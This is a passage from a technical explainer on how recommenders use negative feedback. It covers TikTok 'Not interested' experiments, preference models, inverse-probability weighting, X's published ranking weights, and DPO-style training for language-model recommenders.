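The researchers ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds. A language model decided which videos were on the topic, and agreed with human raters about 94 to 96 per cent of the time. TikTok adapted quickly. Videos on the topic made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for cooking and for betting, and 38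 per cent for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5 per cent for cooking and 1.5 per cent for each of the others.

The second phase, another 200 videos, tested two ways of showing disinterest. Some clones skipped every video, while others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not interested". In a preliminary experiment on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16 per cent for those that skipped and 4.75 per cent for those that pressed "Not interested". Compared with continued watching, skipping cut the topic's share by 47.5 per cent and pressing the button cut it by 84.4 per cent, which left no significant difference from an account with no history. The clones watched each video before pressing the button, so the press must have outweighed the viewing.

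These percentages come from cooking alone, with two accounts in each condition. In ten of the fifteen full runs, "Not interested" worked better than skipping by a statistically significant margin. In the other five, skipping did about as well.

In the last phase, half the clones carried on as before for 200 more videos, and half began watching videos on the topic again. A clone that had resumed watching counted as a relapse if it received significantly more of the topic than its partner.

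| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

When behaviour changed, the effect of pressing the button therefore lasted better than the effect of skipping, but it did not always last. These relapses differ somewhat from an effect that fades with time, because the accounts brought the topic back by watching it again. A person who starts watching cookery again may have changed her mind, and then it would be right for the feed to show her more of it. The count for betting may be low because TikTok treats the topic more cautiously, or because so few betting videos remained that the accounts had little to resume watching.

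The accounts were more single-minded than people are, since each had one interest, never liked or followed anything, and always rejected its topic. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size, and they point out that a statistically significant drop can still be smaller than a person expects. TikTok hides "Not interested" behind a long press or inside the Share menu.

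### Measuring it from inside the company

A company that owns the recommender can measure its response to feedback by running it on simulated histories, without having to imitate an account's history from outside. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google did this for a short-form content service with billions of users. The system predates the language-model recommenders in this field, but the measurement would work on any recommender that engineers can run this way.

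The researchers created simulated users who each consumed a random series of 49 recommended items. At the fiftieth item, the simulation split into two branches. The user spent a long time on the item in both, but pressed dislike in only one. The researchers then compared the next recommendations in each branch, counting how many came from the same creator or the same cluster of similar content. Since the branches had identical histories, the dislike was the only possible cause of a systematic difference.

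The team wanted to test a change to the retrieval model, which gathers the candidates. Its training had rewarded it for predicting what people would enjoy, and dislikes played no part. The researchers added a penalty for giving a high probability to disliked items. If *p* is the probability that the model gives an item for a particular user, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

−Σ *r* log *p* − Σ *w* log(1 − *p*),

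where the first sum covers items with positive feedback, the second covers items with negative feedback, and *r* and *w* are weights. Engineers could instead put disliked items in the first sum with a negative weight, but the adjustments in training would then grow without limit as *p* approached zero. With the second sum they stay finite.

Over 2,000 simulations, the original retrieval model did not respond to dislikes. Adding dislikes to the model's input history alone reduced similar recommendations after a dislike by about 23 per cent. Also training the model on dislikes reduced them by 60.8 per cent when similarity was measured by content and 64.1 per cent when it was measured by creator. A model may therefore make little use of the feedback it receives.

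The effect on real users was much smaller than the 60 per cent found in simulation. In a live experiment, the full change reduced the rate of dislikes on the homepage by 2.44 per cent, and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.6 per cent. Removing disliked items from the history, as developers of language-model recommenders often do, reduced the homepage rate by 0.84 per cent. The simulated and live results are compatible because the simulation tested one stage of the pipeline immediately after a dislike, whereas later stages of the live service already handled some dislikes, and many dislikes are of items unlike any the person has rejected before. The simulation also covered only one step, so it couldn't detect a response that wears off.

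### Losing all the shoes

A service could score 100 per cent on responsiveness by never again showing anything that resembles a disliked item. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CONREC*, give the example of a shopper who dislikes bulky footwear. Many platforms would block the whole category, so she would lose sandals and running shoes too. The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, used a language model to identify more narrowly what a shopper dislikes. CoNRec uses a person's rejections, clicks and purchases to generate a list of items she would probably reject. The service can prepare this list in advance, then discard any candidate recommendation that is too similar to something on it.

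Training such a model to predict the next item a person will reject works badly because the platform already hides much of what she dislikes most. On Taobao, only 7 per cent of next rejections fell into the person's main disliked category. The shopper who hates bulky boots no longer sees them, so the next item she rejects may be a phone case. The model was therefore trained on everything she rejected over the following seven days, together with items that tended to be rejected by the same people. It was also penalised when its predictions resembled something she later responded to well, which discourages it from treating all footwear as disliked.

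In an offline test, CoNRec had to find the one rejected item among 20 that a person had seen on the same day. It succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent for the best earlier method and 5 per cent for guessing. Without the penalty for resembling items the person liked, it scored 65.3 per cent. These results suggest that a language model can make finer distinctions than a category rule. But the test always contained exactly one item to reject, so it doesn't show how many wanted items the filter would remove on a day when it should remove none. The researchers leave live use to future work.

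De Toni and colleagues approach the same trade-off by letting the user choose a limit on the expected share of unwanted items. Their method uses past rejections to set a filter strict enough to keep the share below that limit. A strict filter can leave gaps in the list, which the method fills with videos the user has already watched without rejecting.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model could use a user's words to separate hard constraints from soft ones. For example, "no jump scares" might exclude a film, while "a bit too long" might only move it down the list.

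### An instruction against later behaviour

The relapses on TikTok raise a question that we can't answer by measurement. If someone presses "Not interested" on betting videos in March and watches three in April, should the service follow the button press or the viewing?

There is a good case for letting the effect of a thumbs-down fade over time. People change their minds and forget what they rejected, and few go back to a settings page to undo it. A reader who was sick of football in May may want it again in August, and a service that applied every thumbs-down permanently would become less useful every year.

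Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, argues for March in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* He describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. Watch time alone can't reliably distinguish fear or fact-checking from enjoyment, so a deliberate request is better evidence of what someone wants. If the service weighs that request against behaviour, as Facebook does with requests typed into its new controls, the person can't tell when the request will stop having an effect.

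The case for honoring the request is strongest when the user is trying to stop watching something. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may press "Not interested" because she expects to watch the next betting video she is shown. If three views in April can cancel the press, the control fails when she needs it.

Trattner would let "show less" remain flexible, provided that people understand this, but a pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the person deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't end it. He would also have services say what will fill the space, and keep the accounts a person chose to follow. Pausing disaster videos in the feed, for instance, need not stop someone from finding a newspaper's coverage through search. These promises are specific enough for an engineer to test by checking whether a paused topic returns early and whether "show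 less" reduces a topic against a suitable baseline.

By that standard, a thumbs-down on a football card is a soft request because it has no stated scope or end date. Football can therefore reasonably return to the briefing if the reader starts opening match reports again. If she has paused football until August, it should stay out until then. If she looks up several match reports in June, the service can ask whether she wants to end the pause early.

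## Turning thumbs into a preference model

A preference model uses a reader's thumbs on a few cards to predict her judgement of the rest. It gives each item a score for each reader and turns the score into a probability. (Engineers call it a reward model when they use it to train another model.)

### From a score to a probability

The simplest preference model is logistic regression. If the reader presses one of the two buttons on a card with score *s*, the chance that she presses thumbs-up is

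P(up) = σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, a score of 2 gives 88 per cent and a score of −2 gives 12 per cent. The score can be a sum. If local news adds 1.1 for a reader and football subtracts 0.8, a story about the local football club scores 0.3, which gives a 57 per cent chance of a thumbs-up.

Training finds the numbers in that sum. Let *y* be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The loss on one press is

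−*y* log P(up) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − P(up)),

and training adjusts the numbers to make the total loss over all presses as small as possible. If the model gave a card a 90 per cent chance and the reader pressed thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11. If she pressed thumbs-down, it is 2.30. A model that had given the card only 60 per cent would have lost 0.92 on the same thumbs-down, so confident mistakes weigh most.

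Some people press thumbs-up on nearly everything. Take one reader who approves of 95 of every 100 cards she rates and another who approves of 40. The first reader's thumbs-up says little about the card, though her rare thumbs-down says a lot. Engineers allow for this by splitting the score in two:

*s* = *b* + *q*,

where *b* is a personal offset, the same for every card that the reader sees, and *q* is how much better or worse than average the card is for her. The generous reader's offset is about 2.9 and the stricter reader's is about −0.4. A card with *q* = 1 then has a 98 per cent chance of a thumbs-up from the first and 64 per cent from the second.

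The offset adds the same amount to each of a reader's ten cards, so it doesn't change their order. But leaving it out of training would make any topic that generous raters happen to read look better than it is, and the service would recommend that topic to everyone else.

### Why two thumbs don't make a comparison

People can also give feedback by choosing between two things. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a rating *r* and sets

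P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b).

If *a*'s rating is one point higher, people should choose *a* about 73 per cent of the time. Only the difference in ratings counts, so a personal offset cancels out, because even someone who likes everything has to pick one. Developers of chat assistants often use this model because they can show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Readers of the briefing, however, are never asked to choose between two cards.

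It is tempting to build the comparisons afterwards. Suppose a reader gives a cycling story a thumbs-up on Monday and a tram story a thumbs-down on Thursday. An engineer might record that she prefers cycling to trams, and the algebra seems to support him. If the two presses are independent and both follow the logistic model with the same offset, then, given one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, the chance that *a* got the thumbs-up is

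σ(*s*ₐ − *s*_b),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

The assumption about the offset may not hold. On Thursday the reader may have slept badly, or the tram story may have been the third of its kind on the page. She might have given Monday's cycling story a thumbs-down too if it had arrived that morning. She judged each card by that day's standard and never chose between the two. Two presses from the same morning make a better pair because her mood and the news are roughly constant, but the cards' positions still differ.

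In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) built test pairs from Pandora data. Each pair contained a song that a listener had given a thumbs-up and one that the same listener had given a thumbs-down on the same station. The station matters because people may like a song on one station and reject it on another. Even so, the listener hadn't compared the two songs. To collect real comparisons, a service has to show people two items and ask which they prefer.

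Many recommenders train on something weaker still. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Sampling in Recommendation*, a survey of more than 230 papers, describe a widely used loss called BPR, short for Bayesian personalised ranking:

−log σ(*ŷ*ᵢ − *ŷ*ⱼ),

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's score for an item the person chose and *ŷ*ⱼ its score for one she has had nothing to do with. The formula is Bradley–Terry again, but the "comparison" rests on an assumption that she prefers whatever she chose to anything she didn't, including things nobody ever showed her. The survey also warns about low ratings. Someone who gives a film one star picked it from a large catalogue, so she may still like that kind of film more than the kinds she has never tried.

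### Three thumbs-up and one thumbs-down

Suppose a reader has pressed thumbs-up on three cycling stories and thumbs-down on one. Her approval rate is 75 per cent, but four presses are too few for a reliable estimate. If her first press was a thumbs-up, the same calculation would have given 100 per cent at that point.

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which is a statement of what approval rates are plausible before she presses anything. A common choice is the Beta(2,2) distribution, centred on one half. Its effect on the estimate is the same as adding two imaginary thumbs-up and two imaginary thumbs-down:

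(3 + 2) / (4 + 4) = 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.

If she had given 30 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, the same prior would give 32/44, or 73 per cent, close to her own rate of 75 per cent. The standard deviation of the estimate would also fall, from 16 percentage points to 7. In logistic regression, engineers get a similar effect by adding a penalty for large weights.

Other readers' presses give a better starting point for cycling stories than an arbitrary one half, and using them is called pooling. If readers approve of 80 per cent of the cycling stories they rate, and the engineers decide that this should count for as much as ten presses, the prior becomes Beta(8,2) and the reader's estimate rises to 11/14, or 79 per cent. The estimate for a new reader with no presses is 80 per cent.

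Pooling works badly for people with unusual tastes. Suppose readers give a thumbs-up to only 10 per cent of the stories about church bell-ringing that they rate, and a prior based on that rate counts for twenty presses. If a keen ringer gives a thumbs-up to all three bell-ringing stories she has seen, her estimated approval rate is 5/23, or 22 per cent, compared with 71 per cent under the Beta(2,2) prior. She would need sixteen thumbs-up in a row, including the first three, to reach 50 per cent, and a service that puts her chance at 22 per cent is unlikely to show her that many. Pooling her with similar readers instead of with everyone would help, as long as the service has other ringers and can find them.

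This assumes that somebody has decided which stories are about cycling. A language model makes that unnecessary by turning each article into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that articles on similar subjects get similar lists. The preference model can use these numbers in its sum, so that a thumbs-up on an article about a new bike lane raises the score of an unrated one about cycle parking.

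Items with similar text don't always appeal to the same reader, though. An article in favour of closing a road to cars and an article against it will probably get similar embeddings, but a reader may love one and hate the other. Written complaints could help to separate them. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* proposes a map that links people to the particular aspects they dislike, such as a phone's battery life, alongside the map of what they like. The proposal has no measured gain yet.

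### What to do with silence

In the earlier example of 1,000 cards, users pressed neither button on 956. Approval is 1.4 per cent if the engineers count silence as a thumbs-down and 97 per cent if they count it as a thumbs-up. A model trained on either version would mostly learn to predict who presses buttons.

The model should keep unrated cards in a separate category, neither liked nor disliked. Chen and colleagues, who built the CoNRec filter for shoppers' dislikes, note that the absence of positive feedback usually means neutrality, so reversing a model of likes doesn't produce a model of dislikes. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) presents a method for choosing likely negatives among unrated products, and states that its choices are candidates for training and shouldn't be read as a customer's hidden dislikes. The choices can also reflect what the shop happened to display.

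One way to respect the difference is to predict the steps separately:

P(thumbs-up) = P(seen) × P(press, if seen) × P(up, if pressed).

A card that the reader saw and left alone is evidence about the middle factor only. A card below the point where she stopped scrolling is evidence about the first factor. A candidate that the recommender left out gives no evidence about any of the factors. If she read an article to the end without pressing either thumb, the engineers can use that to predict separately what she will read.

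### What dislikes add

A model that learns only from likes needs something to contrast them with, usually random items that the person hasn't touched. Mei and colleagues found that models learn little from such items. Every version of their models scored above 99 per cent at telling a listener's liked song from a random one, because a random song usually belongs to another genre. The useful task is to rank songs that already suit the station, where a random guess is right half the time.

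On that harder test, training with listeners' real thumbs-down and skips as the negative examples raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points and cut training time by about 60 per cent. Giving the model the same negative feedback as part of the listener's history added only about half a point. Ma and colleagues also tried drawing many random songs and using the one the model could least distinguish from a liked song as the negative example. This helped until the draw reached about a thousand songs and then started to hurt, probably because a draw that large tends to include false negatives, which are songs the listener would have enjoyed.

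About a third of the Pandora listeners in the data skipped songs but never gave a thumbs-up. A model that accepts skips in the history can personalise these listeners' stations too.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) point out in *Beyond Positive Signals* that the histories fed to recommenders normally contain only clicks, purchases and finished videos, although positive behaviour made up just 7.4 per cent of one of their data sets. They kept the histories the same length but replaced some of the items with recent ones that the person had skipped or barely watched, each with a marker showing which kind it was. Across five model designs and three public data sets, this raised AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, by between 1.9 and 9.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from mixing in the skips with a simple marker, and the rest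 came from a more elaborate mechanism that took account of each skip's relevance to the candidate item.

The model doesn't have to assume that a skip is a dislike, because it learns during training what a skip predicts. But in these tests skips were used to predict engagement, and ignored items counted as negative examples. The result supports using skips to forecast clicks and watching, but is weaker evidence about what people like.

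In *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025) trained a recommender with separate networks for liked and disliked items. They scored how high the model ranked the next item a person liked, giving more credit near the top of the list. They also measured the gap between that score and the same score for disliked items. The table compares the best version of their method with the best of three earlier methods.

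| Data | Ranking of liked items | Gap between liked and disliked |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films, 1 million ratings | +11% | +8% |
| MovieLens films, 20 million ratings | 0% | +1% |
| Amazon toys and games | −8% | +33% |
| Kion films and television | 0% | +2% |

On the toy reviews, the new method was much better at keeping disliked toys away from liked ones, but worse at finding the toy a person would like next. The "disliked" label is also somewhat doubtful. The researchers set the dividing line at the median rating, which for toys was five stars, and 38 per cent of reviews fell on the negative side, so a four-star review must have counted as a dislike. On Kion, a dislike meant that someone watched only a small part of a film. These labels are less clear than a thumbs-down, so the gains may be larger or smaller with thumbs.

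### Giving rare thumbs more weight

Even with good negative examples, thumbs are a biased sample, because the service chose which cards to show and readers chose which of those to rate. Inverse-probability weighting, which statisticians first developed for surveys, corrects for this by giving more weight to thumbs the service was less likely to receive.

Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if a reader gave an item a thumbs-up and 0 if she gave it a thumbs-down, and let πᵢ be the probability, beforehand, that the service would get her rating of that item. The estimated approval across all *N* pairs of a reader and an item is

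(1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the pairs with a rating. To train a preference model, engineers multiply the loss on each press by 1/πᵢ in the same way.

Suppose the briefing has 1,000 readers, of whom 200 are gardeners, and an article about allotments. The recommender shows it to half the gardeners and to one in twenty of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone who sees the article rates it. Of the 100 gardeners who see it, 90 press thumbs-up. Of the 40 others, 8 do. The raw approval rate is 98 out of 140, or 70 per cent. With weighting, each gardener's thumbs-up stands for two readers and each of the others' for twenty:

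90/0.5 + 8/0.05 = 180 + 160 = 340.

So about 34 per cent of all readers would like the article, less than half the raw figure.

When people can ignore the buttons, π must be the chance that the service shows the card multiplied by the chance that the reader then presses. The earlier example had 14 thumbs-up at a pressing rate of 2 per cent and 30 thumbs-down at 10 per cent, and dividing by those rates recovers the 700 liked and 300 disliked cards. But the log contains opinions only from readers who pressed, so the two rates must come from another source, such as the survey on randomly chosen cards.

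The method becomes unreliable when a probability is close to zero. Suppose the recommender shows the allotment article to non-gardeners only one time in a thousand, and exactly one of them sees it. Her rating counts as a thousand people's ratings, so the estimate is 118 per cent if she likes the article and 18 per cent if she doesn't. The errors would cancel out over many such articles, but the estimate for this one is useless. Engineers often cap the weights, for example at 50, which rules out absurd results but shifts the estimate back towards the views of people who usually see such articles.

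Weighting can't correct for a card that had zero probability of being shown, because that card has no thumbs to weight. A recommender that always picks the same ten cards from the same candidates gives every other candidate a probability of zero. The briefing could instead fill one of the ten places at random and record the odds, though its readers would see some dull cards.

A wrong probability is harder to notice. If the engineer believes that the recommender showed the article to one non-gardener in ten, when it was really one in twenty, the estimate falls from 34 to 26 per cent. That figure looks plausible, and the engineer couldn't detect the mistake from the thumbs alone.

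### From several predictions to one score

The clearest public example of a formula that combines several predictions into one score is the For You feed on X. It has no thumbs, but it does have a close relative, the "Not interested" button. In the description of the feed that X (2026) published with its code, a model predicts the probability that a particular person will take each of a list of actions on a post, among them liking it, replying, or following its author. The service then computes

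score = Σ weight × P(action).

Welcome actions such as likes have positive weights, while "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting have negative ones. Because the system predicts likes and rejections separately, it can score a post near zero if a person would probably scroll past it, without counting the lack of a response as dislike.

X adapted the transformer in its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI had released openly. A transformer is a neural network that relates the parts of a sequence to one another. Those parts are pieces of text in a language model, but X's ranker uses the person's past actions and the candidate posts, and outputs a set of probabilities. Although the ranker borrows a language model's architecture, it doesn't write text, and no one can steer it by typing "less football" into a prompt.

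X added the feed's working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share it. The negative weights are −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for reporting the post. Social Media Today gives the same values, some rounded, from a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. The table applies three of the weights to two invented posts.

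| Action | Weight | Tram photograph | Transfer rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 14% → 0.070 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 1% → 0.050 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.05% → −0.022 | 0.2% → −0.086 |
| Score | | 0.078 | 0.034 |

The person is more likely to like the rumour than the photograph, but the rumour ranks lower because she is 0.15 percentage points more likely to reject it. The weight on "not interested" is about 86 times the weight on "like" in magnitude, so one extra percentage point of "not interested" cancels about 86 percentage points of "like".

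That is a ratio between probabilities, so it doesn't mean that one press cancels 86 likes. After the August release, many people made this mistake with reports, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them, explaining that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A typical post therefore loses less than half as much from predicted reports as it gains from predicted likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the code, points out that a coordinated campaign of reports could still affect a post through moderation or later training.

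Large weights on rare actions also magnify errors. If the true chance of "not interested" is 0.05 per cent and the model predicts 0.25 per cent, the post's score falls by as much as it would if the chance of a like dropped by 17 percentage points. Rare actions are also the hardest to predict, because the training data contain so few of them. *DrEM* (2026) tested a correction for noisy predictions in live experiments on a short-video platform. Follows rose by 1.197 per cent and comments by 1.388 per cent, compared with 0.691 per cent for video views and 0.401 per cent for long views. Offline tests also showed larger gains on the rarer actions, which a correction for noise ought to help most.

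X adjusts the summed score before ranking posts. The code multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, and lowers the score of a second or third post by the same author. Before that, it moves any negative total into a narrow band just above zero, because multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would bring it closer to zero and move a bad post up the list. The code can also lift one little-seen post to around fifteenth place, so people can react to a post the model would otherwise have ranked far down the list.

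The weights are choices, and platforms change them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, about an earlier release, noted that such changes are frequent and that Twitter's weights had already changed once since publication. It also found a high weight on predicted negative feedback. Mick, an X user who follows the releases, puts the recent values at −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like, or about 79 to 1, in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

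Replies show why someone has to choose how much each signal counts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, because angry replies led people to see more of the same. X responded by giving predicted replies more weight on friends' posts. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

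The briefing's engineers would face the same kind of choice with only two buttons. If they scored each card as P(up) − *w* × P(down), they would still have to choose *w*. If an unwanted card spoils a morning as much as four good ones improve it, *w* should be 4. They can't estimate *w* from the thumbs, because no reader has ever traded one card for another.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes EASQ, a system that adds questionnaire answers to the ranking of short videos. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of a video platform, more people said they were satisfied, fewer said they were dissatisfied, and watch time and likes rose. A week is too short to show whether these gains last, but the results suggest that a service can use people's own judgments of the whole experience to guide its ranking without losing engagement.

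## Changing the recommender in response to the thumbs

A preference model makes predictions, but engineers have to alter the recommender to change anybody's briefing. The table lists five ways to alter it, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Method | What changes | When it takes effect | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs in the prompt | The text the language model reads | Next briefing | One reader | Delete the thumb |
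| Written profile | A stored description of the reader | Next briefing | One reader | Edit the description |
| Reordering | The order of the model's suggestions | Once the scores change | One reader or everyone | Switch off the reordering |
| Fine-tuning on approved outputs | The language model's weights | After a training run | Everyone | Restore the old weights |
| Preference training | The language model's weights | After a training run | Everyone | Restore the old weights |

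### Thumbs in the prompt

The simplest method, which needs no training, is to copy a reader's recent thumbs into the prompt. The prompt then includes a line such as "thumbs-down: United held to a goalless draw" along with the next day's candidates. If the reader withdraws that thumbs-down, the service leaves the line out of the next morning's prompt.

Engineers still have to decide how many thumbs-up and how many thumbs-down to include in the model's briefing. While developing the CoNRec filter, Chen and colleagues found that a language model's hit rate at predicting a shopper's rejections fell by 45 per cent when they added products she had responded to well, which outnumbered her rejections by about three to one. They concluded that the long list of likes had drawn the model's attention away from the few dislikes. If a briefing has room for 40 thumbs, engineers could avoid this by reserving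 20 places for each kind.

The other difficulty is limited room. According to the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models that recommend products on Taobao's home page, shoppers there have more than 37,000 recorded actions each on average. A service that includes only the latest thumbs drops older ones as new ones arrive. A reader who presses every day could lose her thumbs-down on football within weeks, while one who rarely presses keeps hers for a year.

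### A profile in plain words

A written profile, such as "follows cycling and local transport; less football", takes up less room, and a language model can revise it as new feedback arrives. RecGPT builds its profiles from users' purchases, searches, saved items and close reading of product pages, and leaves out ordinary clicks because they are too noisy.

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that can take feedback from a single tap. For each post, a language model writes a few possible reasons for the feedback, such as the post's subject or style, so a person can object to one thing about the post without typing. The system then updates the person's profile by merging duplicate entries, strengthening recurring ones, removing contradictions and adding related interests.

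When her feed loads, a language model scores each candidate against the profile, with a negative score for anything that matches a dislike. The system drops candidates below a threshold and ranks the rest by

final score = α × match with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement,

where α sets how much the profile counts against the ordinary feed's predictions. If she has expressed a new interest, the system also searches for matching posts in the background.

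In offline tests the matching step was 98.85 per cent accurate, and in live A/B tests the feed's relevance and users' sentiment improved. But accurate matching doesn't show that the profile is right. If the language model has turned one dislike into "no sport", the matching step can apply that line correctly and still remove stories the reader wanted.

She can catch such a mistake if the service shows her the profile. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) presents this as an advantage over the lists of numbers that most recommenders use to represent people. Someone can correct an outdated entry or temporarily ask for a different mood. But a few plain lines can also reveal an illness or a religion to anyone who sees them.

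### Reordering the model's suggestions

Engineers can also leave the language model as it is and rank its suggestions with a separate preference model. The language model suggests more items than the briefing needs, the preference model scores them, and the service shows the top ten. If part of the score is specific to each reader, a thumb can affect the order that reader sees the next morning. The part shared by all readers changes only when the engineers retrain the preference model.

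*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google deployed on a short-video service with billions of users. One language model receives two topics from a person's recent history and suggests topics that would be new to that person, producing five times as many as the service needs. A second language model, trained on people's responses to earlier suggestions, picks the best. Google runs both models in advance for possible pairs of topics, so users don't have to wait for them. An ordinary recommender then chooses the videos.

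The responses were plays, likes, shares and skips, pooled across everyone with the same two topics. In live experiments, adding the second model increased how often people played and finished the recommended videos. It also widened the range of topics they engaged with, but slightly reduced novelty. An earlier attempt to train the first model directly on the scores with reinforcement learning had quickly ruined its output.

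The researchers trained the scorer in two ways. One version learned which of two topics users responded to better, and the other learned each topic's response rate directly. The direct version did slightly better in live tests and trained twice as fast, so Google deployed it. This is encouraging for anyone working with thumbs, which also come one at a time rather than as comparisons.

Typed requests can enter the ranking in a similar way. For *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether people who made various requests would approve of various items. They trained smaller models to imitate those judgements, then added the predictions to the kind of weighted sum that X uses. Each new request needs only one quick language-model calculation. The approvals are a language model's guesses, so users' actual thumbs would be a useful check on them.

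The language model can do the reordering itself. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) tested this on a property-search assistant in April and May 2026 and found a click rate 5.3 per cent higher than with the original retrieval order. The comparison does not show how much users' feedback would add.

### Training on approved outputs

The two most involved methods change the language model's weights. In fine-tuning on approved outputs, engineers collect outputs that readers liked and train the model to make them more probable for similar prompts. The loss is −log π(*y*), where π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to an approved output *y*. The engineers leave cards with a thumbs-down out of the training data.

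Reviewers can supply the approval instead of users. To train the model that writes shoppers' profiles, the RecGPT team generated 90,000 examples with DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and kept 19,000 after people checked them. The trained model then wrote more examples, and the team kept 21,100 that passed checks by people and a language model. In a live test on Taobao's home page, the complete system raised the click rate by 6.33 per cent, time spent by 4.82 per cent and the variety of categories people clicked by 6.96 per cent. Those gains come from three language models and a new retrieval method combined, so they do not show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

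An engineer can undo a training run by restoring the previous weights, but this also discards the improvements from that run.

### Training on pairs

Preference training learns from rejected outputs as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and tested it on dialogue, summaries and the tone of written text. Each training example contains a prompt, an output *a* that someone preferred and an output *b* that she rejected. The loss is

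−log σ(β log[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] − β log[π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)]).

- π(*a*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred output, and π₀(*a*) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before training. Their ratio starts at 1 and reaches 2 if training doubles the probability.
- π(*b*)/π₀(*b*) is the same ratio for the rejected output.
- β controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to bring the loss down.
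- σ, the logistic function, turns the difference into a probability that *a* is better, and −log makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

Suppose training doubles the probability of a cycling story and halves that of a tram story. With β = 1, σ gives 80 per cent and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 53 per cent and a loss of 0.63, so training keeps raising the cycling story's probability relative to the tram story's. Pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order have the most effect.

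DPO needs no separate preference model, because the language model's own probabilities serve as one. Rafailov and colleagues began with the usual aim of earning a high reward without moving far from the original model. For the model that best achieves this, the reward for an output is

β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + a quantity that depends only on the prompt.

That quantity takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for both outputs, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. It would not cancel with a single output, so DPO needs pairs of outputs for the same prompt.

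Thumbs rarely provide them. In the earlier example, readers gave 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down to 1,000 cards in 100 briefings. If the thumbs were distributed at random, only about three briefings would have at least one of each.

*Align³GR* (2025) says such training is still hard for recommenders partly because feedback is sparse and implicit. It builds on newer methods that start with easy pairs and move on to harder ones. Another solution is to have judges make the comparisons. Xu and colleagues use several language models as judges, and use DPO to bring Meta's system closer to human judgements.

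A recommender can also set one chosen item against several others. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extended DPO to this case and called the result S-DPO. If *r* stands for β log(π/π₀), the loss for a chosen item *a* and rejected items *b*₁ to *b*ₖ is

−log [e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*₁) + … + e^*r*(*b*ₖ))].

The fraction is the estimated chance that *a* beats all the others. It starts at one quarter when there are three rejected items. When there is only one, the formula is the same as DPO's. Training pushes down hardest on the rejected items with the highest *r*.

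The researchers tested how often a language model picked the right item from a list.

| Data | DPO, one rejected item | DPO, three rejected items | S-DPO, three rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads books | 63.8% | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| LastFM music | 63.4% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| MovieLens films | 49.5% | 49.5% | 52.6% |

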